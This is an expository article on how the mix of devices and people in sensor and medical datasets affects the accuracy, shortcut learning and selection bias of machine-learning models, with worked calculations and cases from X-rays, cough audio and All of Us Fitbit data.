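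Small groups can easily produce extreme results. *Handwritten Digit Leakage from Smartphone Motion Sensors* (2026) describes an attempt to identify digits that people drew with a finger on a phone, from the phone's motion sensors alone. On nine phone models held out of training, accuracy ranged from 22.2% to 81.4%. Both extremes came from phone models with only three participants each. The phone model with the most data, 940 recordings from 20 participants, had an accuracy of 56.7%. Without the counts, a reader might conclude that one phone leaks digits and another is nearly safe, when the difference could easily come from the six people who used them.

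Statistical models can use patterns from the whole dataset to make estimates for small groups more stable. *Model-based metrics* (2021) tests this approach, partly on hospital readmission records. The approach tended to reduce estimation error most in small groups and made little difference in large ones. Using such a method requires knowing which group each test recording belongs to.

### When per-group results carry over

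*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which test results can predict a model's error in a target population. First, cases with the same measured characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes in the test data and in the target population. Second, every combination of characteristics found in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the test data. The paper concerns medical prediction, and its main example applies a lung cancer model from a clinical trial to the wider population eligible for screening.

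The first condition can fail when a report covers too few attributes. Suppose half of device B's test clips came from indoors, where the model scored 80%, and half from outdoors, where it scored 60%, which gives the same 70% as before. If B's owners make 90% of their recordings outdoors, accuracy on B in use is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62%, and overall accuracy is 74.0% instead of 78.8%. The per-device results were correct, but B's mix of indoor and outdoor recordings changed.

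To get this right, a reader would need results for each combination of device and place. Those results are less certain, because the outdoor figure for B is based on only 50 clips and has a margin of error of about 14 points. Breaking the results down removes the error that comes from combining devices and places, but it increases sampling error. Only a larger test set, or one with more recordings from the small groups, reduces both.

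### Reweighting the test set

An analyst can reweight the test clips instead of combining per-group results. Each clip's weight is its group's share in use divided by that group's share in the test set. Clips from A get a weight of 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44, and clips from B get 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A's 828 correct clips then count as 368 and B's 70 as 420, which makes 788 out of 1,000, or 78.8% again.

With a single attribute such as device, reweighting gives the same answer as combining the per-group results. With many attributes, there are too many combinations to count separately, so both methods need a statistical model. Combining results uses a model that predicts the error for each kind of case, while reweighting uses one that predicts how likely each kind is to appear in the test data. Morrison and colleagues combine the two models in an estimate that is right in large samples if either model is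 correct.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because a few clips do most of the work. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits to Kish (1965):

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6² ≈ 3,778. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 3,778, or about 265 clips. If only 10 of the 1,000 clips had come from B, each would have needed a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would have been about 28.

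The formula is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, examined how statisticians derived it for computer simulations and found that it relies on several strong approximations. In the example, the formula gives an effective sample size of 265 clips, which is too optimistic. A sample of that size would have a margin of 4.9 points, but the true margin is 5.4, which corresponds to about 217 clips. The formula accounts only for the weights, and here the heavily weighted clips also have more variable results.

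A better mix in the test set avoids most of this loss. Rolf and colleagues prove that, for a given model and target mix, the estimate is most precise when each group's sample size is proportional to its target share times the standard deviation of its errors. For 1,000 clips, this means 283 from A and 717 from B, which cuts the margin from 5.4 points to 2.4. A simple 400/600 split does almost as well.

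Reweighting is impossible without device labels. If a dataset's publisher states that 10% of clips came from B but does not mark which ones, nobody can tell which clips should get the weight of 6. A label on every recording is therefore more useful than a table of totals, because readers can count the shares, calculate results for each group and reweight to any mix they expect.

Reweighting also fails for a group with no data. Suppose 20% of recordings in use come from a new device C, with 40% each from A and B. The weight for C would be 0.2 / 0, which is undefined. A and B contribute 0.4 × 92 + 0.4 × 70 = 64.8 points, and C could add anything from 0 to 20, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 64.8% to 84.8%. A reader who knows that C is missing can calculate this range, but one who doesn't might reweight A and B to fill the gap and report 81%.

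### How the training mix affects accuracy

So far the model has stayed the same and only the mix of recordings has changed. For the effect of the training mix, Rolf and colleagues use a scaling model, an equation that predicts the error on each group from the amount of data:

errorᵢ ≈ σᵢ² / nᵢ^p + τᵢ² / n^q + δᵢ

- nᵢ is the number of training recordings from group i, and n is the number from all groups together.
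- σᵢ² sets the size of the error that only data from group i can reduce, and p sets how quickly it falls.
- τᵢ² sets the size of the error that data from any group can reduce, and q sets how quickly it falls.
- δᵢ is the error that remains however much data the developers collect.

Suppose device B supplies 1,000 of 10,000 training recordings, with σ² = 6, τ² = 1, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.10. The three terms are 0.19, 0.01 and 0.10, so the error on B is 30%, as in the example above. Replacing 1,000 of A's recordings with 1,000 more from B would lower B's error to about 24%. Adding 10,000 recordings from A instead would lower it by only 0.3 percentage points. No amount of data from either device would bring it below 10%, because the last term stays at 0.10.

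The equation uses counts, so percentages alone are not enough for training data either. A 10% share is 100 recordings in a dataset of 1,000 but 100,000 in a dataset of a million, and the expected error on that group is very different in the two datasets.

Rolf and colleagues also used the equation to find the training mix with the lowest average error across a population. If the groups differ only in size, each group's best share of the training data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 0.5, a device that 10% of people use should supply about 19% of the training data. Matching the population's proportions would therefore not give the best average accuracy, because small groups gain more from each extra recording.

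To test these ideas, the researchers used five datasets, consisting of photographs of animals and vehicles, skin images, book reviews, records of online students and census records. They divided each dataset into two groups and varied one group's share of the training data from 0 to 100%, keeping the total size fixed. Average error changed little in the middle of that range, but rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the photographs, or when people aged 55 and over supplied less than 20% of the skin images. Error for each group often changed considerably even where the average was almost flat, so the average alone would have hidden the effect of the training mix.

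The researchers then estimated the equation's terms. For the photographs, nearly all of a group's improvement came from its own data. For the skin images, data from other groups helped with patients under 55 but barely helped with older patients. Doubling a group's own data cut the equation's first term by about 30% for the photographs but only about 10% for the skin images.

Rolf and colleagues also tried reweighting during training, which makes mistakes on an under-represented group count for more. Reweighting and a related method, which concentrates on the group with the highest error, helped most when a group's share was very small. Neither helped as much as a good mix of data, and reweighting increased the error on book reviews. One reason is that weights cannot create new examples. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) notes that they reduce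 the effective sample size in training, as they do in testing. The standard methods also need a group label for every training example, though some alternatives need labels only for a smaller validation set.

The equation is better at describing broad trends than at choosing a mix of training data. In one experiment, the researchers fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average, this lowered error for the worse-off group without raising overall error. But for a set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one group ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

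More data did not always help either. The skin images came from several studies, and one, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Removing SONIC raised AUROC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. All of SONIC's images were benign, so the label was tied to the source. A developer who knew only the total number of images would have had no reason to try leaving SONIC out.

### Evidence from phones and microphones

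None of those five datasets came from phones or wearables. The equation also can't describe a device missing from the training data, because the first term grows without limit as nᵢ approaches zero.

Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, tested that case with cough recordings from Zambia, used to screen for tuberculosis. An audio recorder and three models of phone had often recorded the same participants at the same time, so the researchers could change the device while keeping the people nearly the same. Models trained on one phone scored an AUROC of 0.675, 0.655 or 0.725 on the audio recorder, depending on the phone, and a model trained on all three scored 0.732. Training on three devices still did better when the researchers cut the data to the size of a single-device set, so the variety of devices helped, not just the number of recordings.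 The gain over the best single phone was only 0.007, but nobody could have known in advance which phone would be best.

Two studies of motion data had different results when phones were missing from the training data. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) removed one phone at a time from the training data, then one carrying position at a time, and compared the results with those from training sets randomly cut to the same size. Performance tended to fall when the phone was missing but not when the carrying position was. In *Handwritten Digit Leakage from Smartphone Motion Sensors*, accuracy was no lower on phone models missing from training, although the two tests used different people.

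### When balance matters and when it does not

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for such differences in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and bases its prediction on those numbers. If recordings from two groups have similar representations, training on one group should teach the model what it needs for the other, but if the representations are very different, the model needs examples from both.

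To test this, the researchers trained models on a random part of each of four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They then trained the models further on 11 mixes of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. For each attribute, they fitted a straight line to the results to measure how much accuracy on a group rose with that group's share.

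The table gives the slopes for some of the attributes, averaged over the two groups. A slope of 2.6 means that balanced accuracy on a group rises by about 2.6 percentage points as its share goes from 0 to 100%. The researchers retrained either the whole model or only its last layer. The random splits should have no effect, so their slopes show roughly how much noise there is.

| Data | Attribute | Whole model retrained | Last layer retrained |
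|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Random split | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Skin images | Dataset of origin | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin images | Place on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Skin images | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin images | Age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
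| Skin images | Random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Online comments | Before 2017 or later | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Online comments | Random split | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Within each set of images, attributes of the equipment and the source made more difference than age or sex. But sex mattered much more for skin images than for X-rays, so these results don't support a fixed list of important attributes. The year made almost no difference to the comments, but that is little evidence about sensors, since models of students' depression did badly in a new year.

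Alloula and colleagues measured the separation between groups by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They compared recordings with the same label so that differences in how common a disease was would not count as separation. In all three real datasets, attributes with greater separation tended to have steeper slopes. Three better-known explanations did not hold consistently: that a group benefits most if it was rare in the original training data, if the model did badly on it at first, or if its labels were unbalanced.

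The researchers also proved a limit for models that share one internal representation and differ only in the last layer. If the separation is at most ε, changing the training mix can change accuracy on a group by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With a separation of 0.05 and a change of 1 point in overall accuracy, the group's accuracy can change by at most 11 points. The limit was too loose to be useful for the skin images. Even random splits of those images had a measured separation above 0.25, probably because the test set was small.

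To test whether separation causes the sensitivity or only correlates with it, the researchers trained a chest X-ray model with a penalty for separating the groups. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average slope fell from 1 point to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the method is useful for testing the explanation but not as a practical remedy. In two large pretrained X-ray models, balancing the data by view or scanner raised average group accuracy by about three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

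These findings conflict less with Rolf and colleagues' equation than they might appear to. If a group has nothing distinctive for the model to learn, σᵢ is close to zero and the group's own share makes no difference. Alloula and colleagues got very unstable estimates when they tried to fit the equation to their X-ray results, partly because some groups showed no improvement to fit.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reported in November that many unequal mixes did about as well as equal shares, and some did better. The researchers trained models on 343 different mixes of four groups for each of several photograph and text datasets. They then developed a way to calculate which groups to add next. In tests that started from mixes where this method and balancing led to different additions, the method improved accuracy faster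 than moving straight towards equal shares. The calculation requires each group's current share, so it can't be used on a dataset whose composition is unknown.

Finding out which shares do not affect accuracy requires a group label on every recording, because researchers need those labels to measure separation or vary the training mix. Without them, publishers cannot use this research to decide which shares to leave out. The research also covers only training shares, so it gives no reason to leave out test shares.

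Sensitivity also depends on the model. The two large X-ray models separated patients by sex and age more than the researchers' own X-ray model did, although the images came from the same dataset. The publisher of a dataset cannot know which models people will later train on it. The results are a good reason to spend money on balancing some attributes before others, but not to withhold the counts, which the publisher often already has.

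## Can a model learn the device instead of the condition?

A model can learn the device instead of the condition if the two are correlated in the data. If most ill people in a dataset use one phone and most healthy people use another, a model can score well by recognising the phone, without detecting anything about the illness. The same can happen if ill and healthy people make their recordings in different months, rooms or hospitals. The high score disappears once ill and healthy people use the same phones.

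### How the shortcut forms

Every device leaves a trace in its recordings, such as a faint hiss or a missing band of frequencies. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on labelled examples, and any pattern that correlates with the label can help, whatever its cause. The device's trace runs through the whole recording, while signs of illness may be faint or occasional, so the trace is often easier to learn.

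Researchers then usually test the model on a random part of the same dataset. Ill people mostly use the same type of phone in that part too, so the shortcut still works. As a standard precaution, researchers keep all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. This stops the model from scoring well by recognising people, but it doesn't remove the link between phone type and illness.

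Separate totals don't reveal the problem either. In this invented dataset, each phone supplies half of the recordings, and half of the recordings come from ill people:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Phone B | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A rule that labels every recording from phone A "ill" and every recording from phone B "healthy" is right for 950 of the 1,000 recordings, or 95%. A dataset with 250 recordings for each of the four combinations of phone and health status would have the same totals for each phone and each status, but the rule would be right only half the time.

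Accuracy for each phone doesn't reveal the problem, because the rule scores 95% on both. Its only errors are on the 50 recordings from healthy people with phone A and ill people with phone B, all of which it gets wrong. A reader needs results for each combination of phone and label to see this.

Most studies of this problem report AUROC, which here measures how well a model ranks ill people above healthy ones (guessing scores 0.5). For a rule that uses only the device, with two devices and ties counted as half,

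AUROC = 0.5 + (share of ill recordings from A − share of healthy recordings from A) / 2

In the example, the AUROC is 0.5 + (0.95 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.95. If in everyday use people's choice of phone is unrelated to their health, the two shares are equal and the AUROC is 0.5.

Reweighting can break the link between device and condition in the data, but it reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 190. For the four combinations of device and condition to count equally, each of the 50 unusual recordings needs a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 0.53.

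### Lung sounds

ICBHI, a widely used set of lung recordings, has a milder form of this imbalance. It contains 6,898 breathing cycles from 126 patients and is used to train models to detect crackles and wheezes. *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* (Kontogiannis, Tzamalis and Nikoletseas, 2026) reports that one of the dataset's four recording devices supplies 63% of the cycles but more than 80% of those labelled as crackles. Crackles therefore make up at least 34% of that device's cycles and at most 15% of the others'. By the formula above, predicting crackles only from whether that device made the recording would give an AUROC of about 0.62.

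Of the 126 patients, 122 have recordings from only one device, so there is almost no way to compare the same chest across devices. The place on the body also matters, since 35% to 40% of cycles from the back and sides of the chest are abnormal, compared with 29% of those from the windpipe.

Kontogiannis and colleagues tried to correct for these differences by adding the device, the recording site on the body, the patient's age and body mass index, and the length of the breathing cycle to the model's inputs. The average of sensitivity (the share of abnormal cycles detected) and specificity (the share of normal cycles recognised) rose from 60.2% to 64.1%. This gain is hard to interpret because the same device recorded most of the crackles in the official test set. The model may have used the added information to correct for the device's effect on the sound, or to help predict the label directly.

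### Hip X-rays

The clearest demonstration comes from medical imaging, a close analogue because scanners mark their images much as microphones mark their recordings. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, only 3% of which showed a fracture. The researchers used a neural network to convert each image into numbers, then trained simple models on those numbers to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 features of the hospital's process.

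All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for telling apart the two most common scanner models, 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer, 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture itself. A model that used only the process information, without the image, predicted fracture better, with an AUROC of 0.89.

Badgeley and colleagues investigated what the image model relied on by changing the test set without changing the model. They kept the 207 X-rays with fractures and picked a similar number without fractures, first at random and then by matching. Matching means choosing, for each X-ray with a fracture, an X-ray without a fracture that is as similar as possible on certain variables.

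| Test set | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| All test images | 0.78 |
| Fractures and randomly chosen others | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient traits, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

In the second row, fractures rose from 3% to 50% of the test images and the AUROC barely moved, which rules out the change in how common fractures were as the explanation for the later drop. AUROC measures how often the model scores an image with a fracture above one without, so it doesn't depend on the share of fractures in the test set. The last test set has 207 fractures and 204 other images, which makes 42,228 pairs. The model scored the fracture higher in about 52% of them, and the 95% confidence interval (0.46 to 0.58) includes 0.50, the value expected from guessing.

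Researchers most often match on age and sex, which would have revealed almost nothing here. The result doesn't show that the scanner alone was responsible, because the final step matched on the scanner along with department, order priority and other variables, which tend to be correlated. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that staff route patients through the hospital differently depending on their symptoms, and matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates of the two main scanners.

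A model does not necessarily use an association that exists in its training data. The researchers repeated the test on an earlier hip-fracture model from the University of Adelaide, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. This test was less strict because there were fewer variables to match on, but the Adelaide model also had better training data. It had twice as many training images, and a first network cropped each one to the hip joint so that a second could process the joint at high resolution. The New York model had only 572 training images with fractures and used whole X-rays shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, in which a fine crack may not have been visible.

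### COVID-19 from coughs and speech

During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or voice. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) counted 93 papers that had reported evidence that this could work by July 2022, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. They tested the idea for the British government with 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive by PCR.

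Some participants came from REACT-1, a survey that invited random samples of people in England to take a COVID-19 test whether or not they felt ill. Others came from the national Test and Trace service, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. Budd, Baker and colleagues (2024) explain in *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* that the organisers added Test and Trace to obtain more positive cases. As a result, most REACT-1 participants were negative and most Test and Trace participants were positive. Everyone recorded a sentence, some sharp breaths and some coughs through the same website, on their own phone, tablet or computer.

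The confounder in this study was mainly the way people entered it. Coppock and colleagues published a joint table of symptoms and infection, as shares of all participants:

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| No symptoms | 1.3% | 47.8% |

A rule that classifies everyone with symptoms as infected has an AUROC of 0.85 on these people. The best audio model scored 0.846 from the spoken sentence on a randomly chosen test set. The symptom rule would score only 0.73 in an illustrative general population where 2% of people are infected, because symptoms and infection are much less closely linked there.

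Coppock and colleagues then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each in every combination of recruitment source, ten-year age band, gender and six symptom variables, such as cough and sore throat. On this set, the AUROC fell to 0.619.

Two harder tests without matching had not revealed the problem. The model still scored 0.80 when people from certain places, ethnic groups and first languages were held out for testing, and 0.82 when tested only on people who joined after 29 November 2021. Matching within that later group lowered the score to 0.62. People were still entering the study in the same ways, so symptoms and infection remained closely linked, and a later test set, though often a good check, did not expose the problem here.

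COVID-19 can cause a cough, so matching on symptoms removes a real effect of the disease along with the recruitment bias. The matched score of 0.619 therefore measures what the audio reveals beyond a person's own report of symptoms. That was the practical question, since asking about symptoms is cheaper than analysing recordings. In a simulated general population in which 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, audio alone scored 0.733, a model using symptoms and personal details scored 0.757, and the two combined scored 0.787.

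### Tuberculosis and lung disease in 2026

Zhang and colleagues, who found in their Zambian recordings that training on several devices helped, also examined CODA, a collection of coughs from seven countries in Asia and Africa. Both the phones used and the share of participants with tuberculosis differ by country. They closely reproduced the best entry in a public contest based on CODA. That entry had balanced its training data by diagnosis but not by country.

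Where a country's tuberculosis rate was 10 percentage points higher, the model's average predicted probability of the disease was about 12 points higher for people without it and 13 points higher for people with it. A single threshold for a positive result would therefore classify almost everyone in a high-rate country as positive and almost everyone in a low-rate country as negative.

A second model, trained on data balanced by diagnosis and country together, reduced the 12 and 13 points to about 3. Zhang and colleagues also changed the type of model, removed the highest frequencies and trimmed the recordings, so balancing may account for only part of the improvement. The estimates also rest on very few data points because the researchers restricted their CODA analysis to three countries.

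CODA also doesn't show whether the phone was the cause, because phone, country, clinic and patients all change together, as they did when researchers tested the skin-conductance model UME on a new device. The Zambian recordings isolate the device's effect better because the population and clinics stay the same. A model trained on one device still generally did worse on the others.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model without audio, using facts such as age, HIV status and weight loss. Trained in Zambia, it scored 0.75 there and 0.65 to 0.66 on the two other datasets. The audio model scored 0.76 in Zambia but 0.58 on CODA. The researchers conclude that differences in recording matter more than differences between populations, though they acknowledge people in different regions may also cough differently.

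In *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026) still found a signal of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in the voice after matching on age. COPD is a lung disease that becomes more common with age. The study reanalysed 1,246 recordings of a sustained vowel that 68 Swedish participants, some with COPD, had made on their own phones. The original publication described the patients and healthy participants as matched on age, but counting people instead of recordings showed that the patients were clearly older. One healthy participant had supplied a quarter of all the recordings, which was enough to reverse the apparent age difference.

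Age alone predicted the disease with an AUROC of 0.709, and the best model, which used age and voice, scored 0.741, but the dataset was too small to distinguish the two. In 24 pairs of patients and healthy people matched to within two years of age, a model using only age fell to 0.531, while one using only voice scored 0.717. Models trained on both voice and age did worse on the matched pairs than otherwise identical models trained without age, apparently because they relied on age and learned less from the voice. Giving a model the confounder as an extra input, as in the lung-sound study, can therefore make the model depend on it more.

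### What matching cannot rule out

Researchers can match only on recorded variables. Budd and colleagues state that the COVID-19 survey did not record device type, microphone, browser or operating system. The nearest substitute is the sampling rate, which was 48 kHz for 86% of participants and 44.1 kHz for 13%, but many different devices share each rate. The data for the COPD study contain voice measurements but nothing about the phone, microphone or room. Kafentzis and Arvaniti therefore conclude that the voice carries some information beyond age, but that this information might come from the recording conditions.

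By the formula for two devices, for a model to reach the matched COVID-19 score of 0.619 from the device alone, the shares of infected and uninfected people using one kind of device would have to differ by 24 percentage points, for example 62% and 38%. The COPD score of 0.717 would require a difference of 43 points, which in a sample of 24 pairs is about 17 patients and 7 healthy people with the same kind of phone. These figures assume that the model recognises the device perfectly, so a real model would need a larger imbalance. They also assume that the device is the only hidden confounder, but several small ones could add up.

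For COVID-19, a difference of 24 points may be less likely in the matched test set than in the full dataset. Test and Trace contacted people by text, email or phone, while REACT-1 emailed its participants, and people may open a text on a phone and an email on a computer. Matching on recruitment source would remove most of any imbalance this caused, but not an imbalance that arose after people learned their results. Budd and colleagues note that many participants may have known whether they were infected when they recorded themselves, which could have affected their mood, their behaviour and where they chose to record.

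Coppock and colleagues looked for such hidden differences by replacing each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. Every recording then came from someone without COVID-19, so no acoustic sign of the disease should have remained. The AUROC of a simpler model fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the chance level of 0.5. They take this as a sign that some unmeasured confounding contributed to the matched score, but don't consider the test conclusive.

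Recording every participant on the same set of devices removes the need to match participants by device. Each device then has the same share of ill people, so recognising the device doesn't help a model predict the diagnosis. The room and the date can still differ between ill and healthy people, and researchers can check for this only if they write both down.

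## Who is recorded when people use their own devices?

When participants use their own devices, the mix of devices in a dataset also reflects who took part. People's choice of phone or watch depends on their income, education, age and taste, so iPhone recordings differ from Android recordings partly because different people made them. Correcting the signal for hardware does not remove the differences due to who was recorded.

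When people use their own devices, selection begins before any data are recorded. *Chapter 4 Errors of nonobservation*, from an online methods textbook, gives the example of a study that recruits adults in one county through Facebook and tracks their physical activity. To take part, people must use Facebook, see the post, have a fitness tracker, agree to join and keep sharing their data. If tracker owners walk more than other adults in the county, the study will overestimate how much the county's adults walk, even if every tracker is accurate.

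An app that runs on only one operating system excludes some smartphone owners as well as people without a smartphone. Keusch (2023) gives figures for a German study that required an Android phone. Of residents aged 15 and over, 75.8% had a smartphone, but only 49.0% had an Android phone and 16.7% had an iPhone. The requirement therefore ruled out about half of this population before recruitment began.

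In *Person-related selection bias in mobile sensing research*, Schoedel, Reiter and colleagues (2026) used two large panel studies to examine who owns which phone. In samples of 1,218 and 5,123 people, Android owners tended to have less education, lower incomes and lower extraversion than iPhone owners. The researchers also found, in samples of 1,673 and 2,337, that people were more willing to join a phone-sensing study if they were younger, male, more open to new experiences or less neurotic. A study with the right mix of phones could therefore still have too many young people and men.

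These effects were small to moderate, about as large as the selection bias in online surveys. A person's phone doesn't reliably predict their income, but changing the mix of phones in a dataset would still shift its average income.

### Bring-your-own-device studies and race

Cho, Yi and colleagues (2022) collected 15 studies in which participants used their own devices for *Demographic Imbalances Resulting From the Bring-Your-Own-Device Study Design*. Four did not report race or ethnicity, and none of the other 11 matched the US population. The search was not systematic, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge, so it may have missed more balanced studies.

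One of the 15 was part of All of Us, a programme in which the US National Institutes of Health aims to collect health data from at least a million people. More than 80% of the programme's participants came from groups that medical research has historically underrepresented. But those who shared data from their own Fitbits were much less diverse, with 70% non-Hispanic White, 4% Black and 3% Asian.

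Cho and colleagues argue that such an imbalance would be harmless if the disease affected the device's measurements in the same way in everyone and the device worked equally well on everyone. They doubt that both conditions usually hold. Pulse oximeters, which use light to estimate blood oxygen, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients, and most wrist-worn devices use a similar optical sensor.

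The researchers had the same problem in their own study, CovIdentify, which tried to detect COVID-19 from people's wearables. After launching it quickly in April 2020, they found that the communities hardest hit by the disease were the least represented. In response, they worked with local community groups, translated the website into four more languages and gave out devices.

### Who has a Fitbit in All of Us?

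All of Us also began giving out Fitbits in February 2021, through a study called WEAR, which makes it harder to measure ownership from its data. In *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership*, Carrier and Navalta (2026) counted 52,860 Fitbit owners among 633,547 participants, or 8.34%. They defined an owner as anyone with an entry in the programme's table of devices. This definition includes people who got their Fitbit free and leaves out 6,158 people who shared Fitbit data but have no device information. Adding those 6,158 people would raise the share to 9.3%.

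By this definition, 11.2% of Asian participants, 10.3% of White participants and 4.1% of Black participants had a Fitbit. The odds of having one were about 1.26 times as high for women as for men.

Two of the study's other results are easy to misread because they come from statistical models that hold other variables constant. In the model, the odds of having a Fitbit were 1.25 times as high for Hispanic participants as for non-Hispanic participants, but in the raw counts only 5.6% of Hispanic participants had one, against 9.0% of non-Hispanic participants. This is probably because All of Us asks about race and ethnicity in a single question, so people who choose only "Hispanic" have no race on record. The model treats "none indicated" as a separate race, with 0.32 times the odds of White participants. A Hispanic person with no race indicated therefore has 0.32 × 1.25 = 0.40 times the odds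 of a non-Hispanic White person.

Each extra $10,000 in an area's median household income was also associated with 12.5% lower odds of having a Fitbit, the reverse of what one might expect. Carrier and Navalta suggest that free Fitbits reached poorer participants, and that richer people may prefer other brands, such as the Apple Watch. But people with Fitbits lived in slightly richer areas than people without them ($65,999 against $64,848). The negative association comes from a model that also adjusts for poverty, schooling, health insurance and vacant housing in each area, so the adjustment may explain some of it. Readers need the raw shares to know who is in the dataset.

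Carrier and Navalta did not analyse owned and free Fitbits separately because they knew of nothing in the data that distinguished them. The programme's *2024Q4R5 v8 Data Characterization Report*, by Master, Kouame and colleagues, describes a separate table of people who consented to WEAR. Another team separated owned from free Fitbits using WEAR consent and the date of each person's first Fitbit data.

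### Owned and issued Fitbits

*The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, April 2026) describes data from 59,018 people over 14 years. Participants used 41 Fitbit models, and a few people seem to have used five or more devices. The supplement lists the number of participants for each model, but only 89.6% of people have any device information.

Of the 59,018 people, 33,946 brought their own Fitbit (owners) and 25,072 received one from the programme (recipients). The table compares the 54,509 who had at least four days of usable activity data and met the other requirements. Some rows combine published categories.

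| | Owners | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32,035 | 22,474 |
| White | 77.3% | 55.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4.4% | 10.9% |
| Aged 65 or over | 18.5% | 34.2% |
| Household income under $25,000 | 9.0% | 23.4% |
| College degree | 68.7% | 55.9% |
| Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Median daily steps | 6,867 | 5,797 |
| Median sleep per night | 6.8 hours | 6.6 hours |

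Recipients took 1,070 fewer steps a day than owners. They were also older, but age explains very little of the difference. Owners took more steps in every age group, and based on a rough calculation from each group's medians, giving recipients the same age mix as owners would close the gap by only about 60 steps.

Race does not explain the gap in steps either, since the gap was wider among White participants alone, at 1,485 steps. Participants had to belong to at least one community underrepresented in medical research to qualify for a free Fitbit. White recipients probably often qualified because they were older or had poor access to healthcare, and many such people walk less.

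The two groups also differ in collection time. Owners could donate their whole Fitbit history, in some cases back to 2009, so their median includes years before the pandemic, when people walked more. Recipients' data begin in February 2021 at the earliest, which could make the gap look larger than it is. Season has the opposite effect, because many recipients joined between April and June 2023 and the data end that September, so their records cover only spring and summer, when people walk most.

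The devices differ too. *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data* (2023) lists the free models as the Charge 4 and Versa 3, though Patten and colleagues mention that the programme also gave out other versions. The name "Versa 3" could therefore be a proxy for age or income.

### A changing mix or a changing world?

Patten and colleagues found that median daily steps stayed below their pre-pandemic level from 2021 to 2023. They suggest this was likely because recipients, who walk less, joined the dataset in 2021 and because habits such as remote work may have lasted.

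The first explanation is plausible. The median was 6,867 steps for owners alone and 6,454 for owners and recipients together, so adding the recipients lowers the median by 413 steps, or 6%, without anyone walking less.

But the paper's main figure plots ratios rather than step counts. The researchers divided each person's median for each month by that person's median over the whole record, then plotted the median of these ratios across people. If one person always takes 10,000 steps a day and another always takes 5,000, both score 1.0 every month, so adding the second person does not lower the line. Recipients' lower step counts therefore cannot by themselves explain the incomplete recovery in this figure.

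The new mix could still affect the figure, but probably by hiding a decline. Suppose an owner took 8,000 steps a day before the pandemic and 7,200 afterwards, and recorded for the same length of time in each period. The owner's overall median is about 7,600, so the later months score 7,200 / 7,600 = 0.95. A recipient who started in 2022 and always takes 5,800 steps has no earlier months for comparison and scores 1.0. Adding such recipients would move the line up towards 1.0.

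The line could fall because recipients walked more than usual when the tracker was new and then returned to their old habits. Patten and colleagues note that this effect is probably short-lived, but they kept the first days of data. Owners also grew older over the period, and the calculation does not correct for this.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that the mix explains much of the shortfall. WEAR was a small pilot in 2021 and grew gradually in 2022. Large-scale recruitment began only in April 2023, so recipients probably contributed a small share of the data for most of the time that steps stayed low.

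The supplement gives the absolute step counts, where a change in the mix of owners and recipients can directly lower the line. The effect would be largest in 2023, when most of the new people joined. Plotting the counts separately for each group would show how much of any decline comes from the change in mix.

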